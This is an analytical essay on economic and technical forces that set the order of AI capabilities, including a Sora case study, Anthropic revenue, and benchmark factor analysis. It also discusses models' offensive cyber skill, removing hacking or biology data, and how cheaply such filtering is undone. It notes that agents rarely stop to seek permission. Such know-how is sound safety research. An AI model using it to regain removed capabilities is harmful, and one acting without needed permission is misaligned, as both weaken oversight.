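
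### Recognition for dangerous and protective work

Prestige probably leads developers to build autonomy earlier. A developer gets more credit for a proof if no human helped, and OpenAI emphasised in May that its model had solved the Erdős problem autonomously. Nearly all the October papers came from a single prompt to a single agent. Famous problems also take a long time. Alexander Wei compared the 90 minutes an olympiad contestant has per problem with the roughly 1,500 hours a research result might take. A developer that wants to solve more impressive problems therefore has a reason to build systems that can work longer without supervision.

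Some cyberattack research can earn the same kind of admiration. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptography, after a search that used $100,000 worth of tokens and included prompts for "genuinely hard findings". When OpenAI published its ten mathematical results a few days later, Willison (2026) wrote that it was now OpenAI's "turn to flex". This is one blogger's view, but it is usually clear when a new weakness has been found and who found it first.

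Persuasion research has no admired prize or famous unsolved problem. A company that announced the world's most persuasive model would probably be criticized more than praised. Prestige should therefore do little to speed up this research, though fear of criticism might stop companies from publishing their results without stopping the research itself.

Safety work often goes unrewarded because its successes are hard to see. OpenAI's model answered that it could not solve the hardest problem of the 2025 olympiad, instead of inventing a solution. Brown considered this an improvement, because mathematicians had complained about convincing wrong answers from earlier models. But the answer earned no points, and a flawed attempt can earn partial marks, so a developer that cared only about its rank might prefer a model that always attempts a solution.

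Much safety research also has no agreed test of success. Researchers may disagree about whether they have really explained why a model gave an answer, and a company has little to announce when its monitoring system prevents an accident. A company can also get credit for a safety promise long before anyone can tell whether the promise has been kept, as with OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team.

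This account is mostly reasoning from incentives. We can't say how large any difference in standing is between safety and capability work without comparing citations, prizes and job offers for papers of similar quality. The case of the protein researchers suggests that funding can change how much people race. Groups with a mission to cover many proteins did better work on the important ones than their more competitive colleagues, but only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's.

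## Revenue, investors and government money

The structural biologists who raced less had a public funder that wanted many proteins covered. AI developers, by contrast, get most of their money from customers and investors, and much less from governments. Customers pay for what a model can do now, while investors may pay for what it could do in ten years, and a military may want things that no business would buy.

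### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Axios reported that the app topped Apple's App Store charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for it and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the Disney deal ended before either company had paid the other.

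Sora had just over a million weekly users in early 2026, compared with about 900 million for ChatGPT, according to Fast Company Middle East. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Many outlets repeated this figure, but the Journal sentence quoted by Kotaku attributes it to one unnamed person, so the repetition adds no evidence. The Journal also reported that daily users had fallen below 500,000. If both figures are right, OpenAI was losing at least $2 a day for each daily user, or about $60 a month, three times the price of its $20 monthly subscription.

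OpenAI could have afforded to keep Sora running, since a loss of $365 million a year is less than 3% of its 2025 revenue, which Quartz (2026) puts at $13.1 billion. The shortage of chips better explains the shutdown. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, which relays the Journal's reporting, reports that OpenAI shut Sora down to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model, code-named Spud, rather than to escape Sora's bills or copyright problems.

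Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and earns $3 an hour from video or $5 from coding. A company that could rent as many chips as it liked would sell both, since both are profitable. A company with a fixed number of chips would serve its coding customers first, because each hour spent on video instead would earn $3 rather than $5. A shortage of compute can therefore lead a company to drop even a profitable product, and Sora apparently wasn't profitable.

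Greg Brockman gave a similar account to Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI's two top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it didn't have enough compute even for those. He also called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and said that pursuing both branches was very hard while compute was limited.

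OpenAI dropped its video generator but kept its image generator, which uses the same architecture as GPT. Images and video are both hard for a program to grade, so ease of checking can't explain the choice. But the image generator was also very popular, so we can't tell whether OpenAI kept it because of its popularity or because of the shared technology.

### Competition for coding customers

Brockman also said that OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in coding. Its models had long had the best results in programming competitions but little exposure to the messy code that real companies use. Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI began to take the problem seriously, and a team started building training environments that resembled everyday software work. By April 2026, Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up.

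This is fairly direct evidence that customers affect which capabilities a developer builds. OpenAI first became good at competitive programming problems, which are easy to check and bring recognition. It put serious effort into ordinary software work only later, when Anthropic was ahead. A study that treated both as a single coding capability would miss this change.

The Decoder article *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* gives pressure from Anthropic as the main reason OpenAI closed Sora. If so, Anthropic's progress in coding led OpenAI to put more of its own resources into coding. Acemoglu's basic model leaves out this kind of defensive response, which may lead several large companies to crowd into the same capability and neglect others.

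OpenAI was also preparing for a possible initial public offering. Axios pointed out that closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety complaints before such an offering. Both this motive and the shortage of compute could have contributed to the closure, but a planned offering would have been a reason to drop a harmful or embarrassing product even if compute had been plentiful.

In April OpenAI broke up another unit, OpenAI for Science, and divided its work among the company's model, product and infrastructure groups. The unit's research tool, Prism, went to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Kevin Weil, who led the unit, and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, both left OpenAI. Quartz reported that Peebles argued research like Sora's needs protection from a company's main product priorities.

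Closing a unit doesn't necessarily end its research. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts six months after breaking up its science unit. Sora's researchers moved to world simulation for robotics. OpenAI had already justified video models as a step towards AI that understands the physical world when it launched Sora 2.

### What happened to AI video

Besides cancelling the Sora app, OpenAI decided against paying to train a new model, proposed by Sora's team, that would generate videos inside ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. By then Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on a leaderboard of video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Customers could still get AI video from other companies, and it was probably better than what OpenAI had been selling.

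One company's decision to drop a capability may do little to delay it. Google and xAI kept working on video after OpenAI dropped Sora, and later that year The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described OpenAI's plans to return to it. To estimate how revenue affects which capabilities get built first, we need to look at all the leading developers, because a case like Sora mostly shows how one of them ranked its options when it was short of chips.

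Several companies developed models that generate realistic video without using automatic grading, so a large supply of recordings was enough to achieve that realism. Despite the acclaim for its video models, OpenAI supported them for only about two years after previewing the first in February 2024.

### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and the filings for its share sale show how quickly that market grew. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The number of business customers bringing in more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. In the third quarter, revenue reached $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz describes that growth as a slowdown.

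Coding was an important source of revenue for Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the enterprise coding market. These figures don't show coding's share of Anthropic's total revenue, because customers can also buy direct access to the models and build their own coding tools.

Office workers who don't write code bring in much less revenue per person than programmers, averaging under $75 a month each on Anthropic's enterprise plan (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 1.1 million of them for every $1 billion of yearly revenue. But there are far more office workers than programmers, so they could still be the larger market.

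This low spending is weak evidence that office work has little value to a developer. People may spend little because the models are still poor at their jobs, in which case revenue is low partly because developers worked on coding first. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work it introduced in January 2026, was adopted faster than Claude Code had been at the same stage. This suggests that some of the demand existed before there was a usable product.

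This objection applies less to the Sora case, because OpenAI had already built the product and could see how many people wanted it before deciding.

Revenue also pays for research. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion, or about 60% of its revenue, on compute for model research and development in the first half of 2026. A company that earns most of its money from programmers can spend some of it on another capability, but it would risk the income that funds its research.

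The risk is high because AI models go out of date quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $1 a year is worth $10 if it lasts forever, as in the basic economic model, but only about 50 cents if it lasts half a year. A developer therefore has a strong reason to choose research that will also improve its next model, and to keep improving whatever its current customers use most.

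Anthropic's top five customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Fried reports, an average of 5% each. Losing one of them would hurt Anthropic more than losing thousands of small customers. If a big buyer asks for better results on old banking software, for example, Anthropic has a good reason to train for that, even if few other people need it.

### Why investors may prefer distant prospects

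Some projects appeal to investors long before they have customers. Suppose one project will earn $1 billion a year from now on. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth $10 billion. Another will earn nothing for five years, and then has a 10% chance of earning $50 billion a year. The second project is worth about $31 billion, although it will probably never earn anything. If its chance of success is only 2%, it is worth about $6 billion, and the first project is the better investment.

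The choice depends on whether the chance is above or below roughly 3%. Nobody can estimate the prospects of an unbuilt technology that precisely, so an investor's general optimism about AI can determine which project gets funded.

Investor funding favours general-purpose systems, because an investor who doesn't know which tasks will be profitable in ten years can fund a model that might do many of them. It also favours AI that automates research, since such a system could improve every later product. Anthropic has told investors that it must "close the loop" by automating research in order to keep up with its rivals.

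Sam Altman said of Sora's closure that OpenAI needed to concentrate compute on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. OpenAI was already selling coding agents but had not yet built the automated researcher. Work on coding helps with both, so we can't tell from the closure how much OpenAI was motivated by current sales and how much by the hope of automating research.

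Investors are paying for more than current earnings. OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 valued it at $852 billion, about 65 times its 2025 revenue. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, Tully reported an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of the year was $1.62 billion. If the full-year figure were twice that, the valuation would be more than 550 times annual adjusted operating income.

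These prices don't show which future products investors have in mind. Some may expect AI to transform science, while others may expect companies to buy much more software. Fried quotes an analyst who was optimistic because businesses outside China already spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. An investor with that view would want Anthropic to improve the kind of product it sells now.

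Investors can also make a developer more cautious. OpenAI was cutting expensive side projects ahead of a possible share sale, perhaps because public investors would look closely at its losses. Tully reports that Anthropic has contracts for about $630 billion of compute and can't cancel 70% of them by value, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it finds customers for the capacity. Bills of this size make products that sell soon more attractive, even to a company whose investors hope for something much more ambitious.

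### What start-ups build and what workers want

Smaller companies often build products on top of the large developers' models. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* compares what these companies offer with what workers want. In its survey, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations said which of their own tasks they wanted AI agents to automate, and 52 AI experts assessed what agents could do. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks, which the researchers matched to companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor.

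In the study, 41.0% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. AI could already do some of these tasks but not others. Many tasks that workers did want to automate got little attention.

Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks and neutral or negative about the other 54% or so. If the researchers drew the line between high and low desire in the same place, start-ups that picked tasks at random would have landed on low-desire tasks about 54% of the time, compared with the actual 41.0%. Start-ups would then be doing somewhat better than chance at choosing what workers want, though they would still be far from following workers' wishes closely.

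A mismatch is to be expected, because employers usually buy the software. An employer may want a product for the same reason a worker dislikes it, because it could replace her. Workers' most common fear about automation was lack of trust in AI (45%), followed by losing their jobs (23%). Only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media got a positive rating. If professionals had controlled the spending, AI for creative work would probably have attracted even less money.

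WORKBank is better evidence of how companies use AI capabilities than of which capabilities developers train first. A start-up with ten employees has to build on whatever models it can rent. It can still influence later training, because a large developer may notice which products sell and start training models for them.

### Military demand and public research money

Governments were more important to AI when it had few customers. *The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) examined 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019, and used the citations between them to estimate how much each patent had influenced the later inventions that built on it, directly or indirectly.

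Federal agencies and other government bodies held 929 AI patents, and the Navy, Army and Air Force accounted for 63% of them. Another 3,597 patents acknowledged government funding, mainly from the Department of Defense. These patents were few but had an unusually large influence on what came later, especially those that government bodies had filed themselves. The effect was strongest in the early phases of AI and weakened as private incentives took over.

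Governments may have chosen fields that were already about to take off. Iori and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar patents with and without public support, and by using another statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the funding. Their results held. But they measured a patent's influence on other patents, which doesn't show whether, for example, speech recognition arrived earlier than it would have without the Navy. The results also provide little evidence about large language models, which were mostly developed after 2019.

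The sums that governments have announced more recently are small compared with what private developers spend. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The US National Science Foundation announced $100 million for university AI institutes in the same month, which would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's research computing at its 2026 rate. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which is less than Anthropic spent on research computing in six months.

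A government can still have a large effect when it wants a capability that nobody else will pay for. An army, for example, needs drones that can pick out a vehicle after an enemy has jammed their radio link, which few offices would use. Even a modest contract can start work on such a capability because no commercial market is funding it. Military money should have little effect on coding, where it is a small addition to a huge market.

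Governments may supply data as well as money. Chinese police contracts gave facial recognition companies access to data, which increased both their commercial output and their sales to the state.

Industrial policy often subsidises chips and data centres rather than particular capabilities. These subsidies can still change which capabilities developers build first, even if officials have no view about the order, because cheaper compute helps most with capabilities that use a lot of it. For example, if a government had paid for enough chips to end OpenAI's shortage, Sora might have survived.

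### Research that came before its market

Revenue explains OpenAI's decisions in 2026 much better than its earlier ones. One of the company's aims in 2016 was to build a robot that could do basic housework (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*). By 2019 it had trained a mechanical hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It gave up robotics in 2020 to work on language models, about two years before ChatGPT brought those models a mass market.

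Sales can't have been the main reason for that change. A working household robot would have had an enormous market, whereas few people in 2020 were asking to talk to a language model. The shortage of robot data is a more likely explanation. Expected profit may also have played a part, but we would need the company's forecasts from 2020 to know how large.

AI models also improved rapidly at mathematics without much of a market for it, although developers hoped the methods would be useful in other products. Sales can't explain why models became good at olympiad proofs before they became good at, say, handling insurance claims, which companies already pay many people to do.

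Revenue seems to matter more once a capability is good enough to sell. Before that, a developer can only guess at demand and is more likely to build what its researchers can get to work. After it starts selling, it can see which products customers keep paying for, and it needs their money to train the next model. Brockman described OpenAI as moving from benchmarks and "almost cerebral demonstrations" to learning from how people use its models at work.

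Robotics shows that a large potential market is not always enough reason to keep a separate team. OpenAI announced a new robotics team in mid-2026 and disbanded it after 166 days, moving the researchers to its main model work and the hardware staff to its applied group. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, links the decision to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots. OpenAI was under financial pressure at the time, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 宋. Other companies were still raising money for robots.

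The disbanded team also faced competition from OpenAI's own general-purpose models. In tests by Nvidia, an agent running one of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed 74.8% of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised robot models. O’Shei (2026) warns in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that simulation results often don't hold up in real factories, where a slow connection to a distant data centre could also make a robot unsafe. But if general-purpose models keep getting better at controlling robots, OpenAI may get much of that ability from training it was already paying for.

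## Whether one capability can be built without the others

If the same training improves every capability, a developer can choose how fast capabilities arrive but not which comes first, and wages, data, prestige and revenue mainly affect the total amount of research. If each capability needs its own training, those factors largely determine the order, and a developer can choose not to build a hazardous capability.

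### A shared factor and specific training

A simple model puts both possibilities into one equation. The level of a capability is

C = λG + S

where G is a general factor that all capabilities share, and that rises with bigger pretraining runs and better training methods. The loading, λ, is how much this particular capability gains when G rises by one point. S is whatever the developer adds by training for this capability alone. It can be negative, if the developer removes data that would have helped.

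As an invented example, suppose that G starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, that nobody does any specific training, and that a level of 60 counts as matching a skilled person.

| Capability | Loading (λ) | Level now | Years until it reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Cyberattack | 0.9 | 45 | 1.7 |
| Persuasion | 0.6 | 30 | 5.0 |

If G rises by 20 points a year instead, all three waits are half as long and the order stays the same. A developer can change the order only by changing S. With 25 points of specific training in the first year, persuasion would arrive slightly before coding. If a developer lowered cyberattack by 9 points by removing data, it would arrive a year later, because general progress adds 9 points a year to it. If G were rising twice as fast, the same removal would delay it by only six months.

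Task-specific training and general capability affect each other. OpenAI's researchers expect the methods they developed for olympiad mathematics to help with other hard problems, in which case some task-specific work also improves general capability. Reinforcement learning on a task does nothing until the model sometimes succeeds at it, so task-specific training may be useless while general capability is low and very effective later.

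### What benchmark scores can tell us

Statisticians look for a general factor by applying principal component analysis to many models' scores on many tests. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to scores on the 39 benchmarks in the organisation's index of general capability. The first component captured about half of the variance. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and even computer-aided design, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at the rest. The second component separated models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from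 those that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. This second component was only slightly larger than one that random data might produce, and the remaining components looked like noise.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest that capabilities are linked. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. If capabilities were largely separate, we'd expect a much bigger difference between the two figures.

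But these statistics can't distinguish abilities that depend on each other from abilities that developers improve at the same time. If a company spends separately on coding and law every year, its 2026 model will beat its 2023 model at both, even if neither kind of training helped the other. Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, including between benchmarks on which current models differ. The analysis of components also filled in missing scores with those of similar models, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

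Epoch AI calls the two explanations the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs all the others, and developers can only raise that one. In the contingent world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to build them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on training tasks for individual industries is better evidence, because a company would have little reason to buy a working copy of expense-report software if it expected its model to learn to file expense reports through general progress.

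Other analyses disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić (2023) found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict partly to the range of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) extended the analysis over time, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. We would expect a general factor to rise and then fall, as in the title, if early progress came mostly from larger pretraining runs and later progress from post-training, where developers choose the tasks. None of these analyses shows what would happen if a developer left out a capability, and benchmark collections contain hardly any tests of persuasion.

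### Where Claude Mythos Preview got its hacking skill

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them repair their systems. Anthropic said this skill was a by-product of improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In the terms of the model described earlier, G went up, and cyberattack skill rose with it because it has a high loading on G.

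The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks, which would be a large S. Nobody has shown that it did, but the idea is plausible. A program can easily check whether an attack worked, and there is an enormous amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic also already had security tests, which it used to check its models for danger, and could have turned similar tests into training tasks. The two accounts make different predictions:

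| Evidence | If the skill was a by-product | If Anthropic trained for it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's other abilities | Coding and autonomy improve about as much | Cyberattack improves much more |
| Equally capable models from other developers | Similar at cyberattack | Much weaker, unless trained on security tasks |
| A copy trained without security data | Nearly as good | Much worse |

On the first prediction, the scores seem to favour direct training. Mythos Preview improved hugely at cyberattacks, substantially at repairing software, and less in most other areas. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

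However, a modest general improvement can look like a leap when a task has many steps. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its lead was smaller in the average number of steps completed, which was 22, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If a model has to get 32 steps right in a row, raising its reliability on each step from 90% to 97% raises its chance of finishing from 3% to 38%. Any improvement in autonomy should therefore have an exaggerated effect on tests like this, even without security training.

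Some testers had an early version of the model, from partway through Anthropic's work on it, and Epoch AI found that this version was very close to GPT-5.5 at cyberattack. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. The two versions presumably shared most of their pretraining, so much of the improvement probably came from post-training. This makes a bigger pretraining run a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because post-training on ordinary software work could have produced the same improvement as post-training on attacks.

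Mythos Preview's improvement was also uneven within security. Epoch AI found that it was clearly better than earlier models at building attacks on known flaws, but could not tell whether it was much better at finding new flaws for the same money. Organisations using the model reported many more flaws, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms.

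The second prediction concerns other developers' models, and the best comparison is Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Fortune (2026) placed K3 in the same range as Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers measured how well K3 could build attacks from known flaws. It scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. So a model can be close to the best in general and far behind at cyberattack, which is hard to explain with a single factor.

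K3 may have been less capable than its general scores suggested, though. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers, and The Decoder thought the cyberattack results gave this accusation some support. A model trained that way would learn whatever the copied answers demonstrated, and those answers might have included little hacking. K3's weakness at hacking would then reflect the choice of answers more than any natural separation between hacking and coding.

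K3 also lagged less on longer tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a set of extended attack scenarios at the end of 2025. The leading closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. This timing fits the by-product account, since all the developers were improving their coding agents. The same timing would be expected if they had all started training on security tasks, which are tempting because they are easy to check.

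### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tested the third prediction on its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released in October 2026 and is K3 with far more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. As this training increased, the model steadily got better at attacking software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot then removed both from the released version's training but kept the general coding tasks.

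The company measured the effect on its own test, which asks a model to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of attack tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

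Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks the model fails, to 19% in the released version. That version also scored 65.7% on a difficult coding benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so Moonshot could remove some hacking skill and still have an excellent coding model. We'd need the other version's score on the same benchmark to know whether the cuts made the model worse at coding.

The full training raised the score by 57.2 points, and 47.7 of them, or 83%, remained without the security material. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That isn't quite right for the full training, which included security tasks, but it is true of the released model if Moonshot's filter worked. This result is the best public evidence that cyberattack skill is mostly a by-product of general training for coding agents.

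It doesn't show that Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is correct. Moonshot's security tasks may have been few or poor, and a developer that set out to train a model to hack might gain much more than 9.5 points from security tasks. Moonshot also started from K3, whose pretraining presumably included much writing about security, and a filter can miss relevant tasks. A programmer who learns to fix a dangerous flaw learns something about how to exploit it, so security tasks may not be clearly separable from the coding tasks that Moonshot kept.

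We can roughly convert the cuts into time. K3.1 Pro came out about 14 weeks after K3. If the score rose steadily, 9.5 points would represent a little over two weeks of progress. The last few tasks are usually the hardest, though, so the log odds of success are a more realistic measure. On that scale, the cuts reversed 27% of the gain, or almost four weeks of progress. By either estimate, Moonshot delayed its own model by less than a month. When general progress is this fast, removing data from a capability with a high loading delays it only briefly.

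Moonshot designed the test and produced all of these scores. By its measurements, an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted a free model for attacking software could already get a better one.

### Removing biology from pretraining

A developer can remove a capability more thoroughly by filtering the subject out of the data before pretraining, and several groups have tried this with biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents that might be relevant to biological weapons. Their simplest filter removed documents containing certain terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. A more careful version used a small AI model to check the suspicious documents and keep the harmless ones.

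O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with harmless biology questions related to weapons. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing a list of options. Filtering did not appear to reduce their other abilities. This is close to the separation that Moonshot failed to achieve. However, the models could still use the missing information if someone gave it to them, so the filter had removed knowledge but not the ability to reason with it.

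*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and pieces of words from the training data instead of whole documents. For the largest models, this reduced performance on medical text about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, because a general factor strong enough to fill in missing subjects would have made it less effective.

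The most informative numbers for the model of loadings come from protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained these models in five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. About a third of the progress on viruses therefore came from general progress, and the rest depended on training on viral proteins.

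That 36% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and most of the lost ability concerned a single family of viruses. Even so, it is much lower than the 83% of K3.1 Pro's improvement in cyberattack that survived Moonshot's cuts. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including when in training the data was removed, so we can't treat the figures as measurements of the same quantity. But a difference in this direction makes sense, because facts about a virus appear in particular documents or sequences, and a model that never sees them has to guess. Attacking software draws on reading code, planning and testing, which a good programmer needs anyway.

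A capability missing from a model at release may be added later. Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing performance by further training the filtered models on the removed proteins, which cost at most about $80 in computing even for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. These low costs matter mainly for open-weight models, since a company that keeps its weights private can prevent outsiders from retraining them. Given these costs, adding the part specific to one capability may be very cheap once a strong general model exists, so another developer may need only a small project to catch up.

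### Whether the order is fixed anyway

Even if capabilities can be built separately, competition may leave developers no real choice about the order. Mechanize, which sells training tasks and wants to automate all work, argued this in a 2025 essay, claiming that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes the essay at length.

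The essay cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been separate for more than 10,000 years yet both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and cities laid out in grids. Inventions also tend to follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. Mechanize estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Mechanize argues that countries could restrict nuclear power, an apparent exception, because coal and gas would do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

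Events in AI strengthen this argument. Other companies kept improving AI video after OpenAI closed Sora. While Moonshot was reducing its model's hacking skill, DeepSeek had an open-weight model that scored higher than Moonshot's did after the reduction. Even if nobody wants a hazardous capability, one with a high loading on general capability will arrive along with the coding ability that customers do want. On this view, a single developer's restraint changes who builds a capability first, while the order in which technologies arrive depends on what is possible and profitable.

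Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, replies that the history is more complicated. People in ancient Mexico built good roads and put wheels on children's toys, but did not use wheels for transport. Wheeled transport did arrive eventually, but if that is enough to support the theory, no delay could count against it. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it became competitive with fossil fuels. The Apollo programme produced technologies that the market might not have funded for decades.

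These examples are better evidence that people can hasten a technology than that they can hold a profitable one back. Hastening one technology without hastening the rest is still enough to change the order in which they arrive. Mechanize itself says that its real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and Drago points out that the company is trying to change the relative timing of technologies in this way.

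The word "roughly" also leaves out differences in timing that account for most of what is at stake. A historian writing in 2200 could reasonably say that an attack capability and the defence against it arrived together, even if people had been exposed for years in between. Building the defence sooner would shorten that exposure without changing the long-run course of technology that Mechanize describes.

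Kulveit, another critic of the essay, objects that it treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He concedes that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and a civilisation that could act on shared intentions could choose its path. For now, the companies that decide what to train are competing with one another, and Mechanize's argument is strongest under that condition.

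## How the forces act on autonomy

Developers have openly set out to build autonomy, whereas cyberattack skill seems to be mostly a by-product of training coding agents. Wages, data, prestige and revenue all give developers reasons to build autonomy, and these forces make it possible to predict fairly specifically where it should appear first.

### What the forces predict

Suppose a programmer needs 15 minutes to give an agent a task and check the result. She can keep four agents busy if each can work alone for an hour, and 32 if each can work alone for eight hours, though a day's work usually takes longer to check than an hour's. Longer unsupervised work therefore saves wages, especially where pay is high. A developer that considered only wages would build agents that can finish longer tasks in law and management as well as in programming.

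The supply of training data favours autonomy in software, because a set of tests can grade a ten-hour repair as easily as a ten-minute one. Long tasks are harder to learn from, since one score at the end gives little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong, but a modest gain in reliability lets an agent finish much longer tasks. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−rt), so the length of task that it finishes half the time is 0.69/r hours. Halving r doubles that length. If training on checkable tasks keeps cutting r by the same proportion, task length will grow exponentially, but only in the kinds of work that resemble those tasks.

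Developers gain prestige through rankings. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a widely shared chart of models by the length of task they can finish, and a place at the top is good publicity. An agent that stops to ask whether it has permission may fail the task. We therefore expect the length of task that models can finish to increase faster than their ability to stop when they should.

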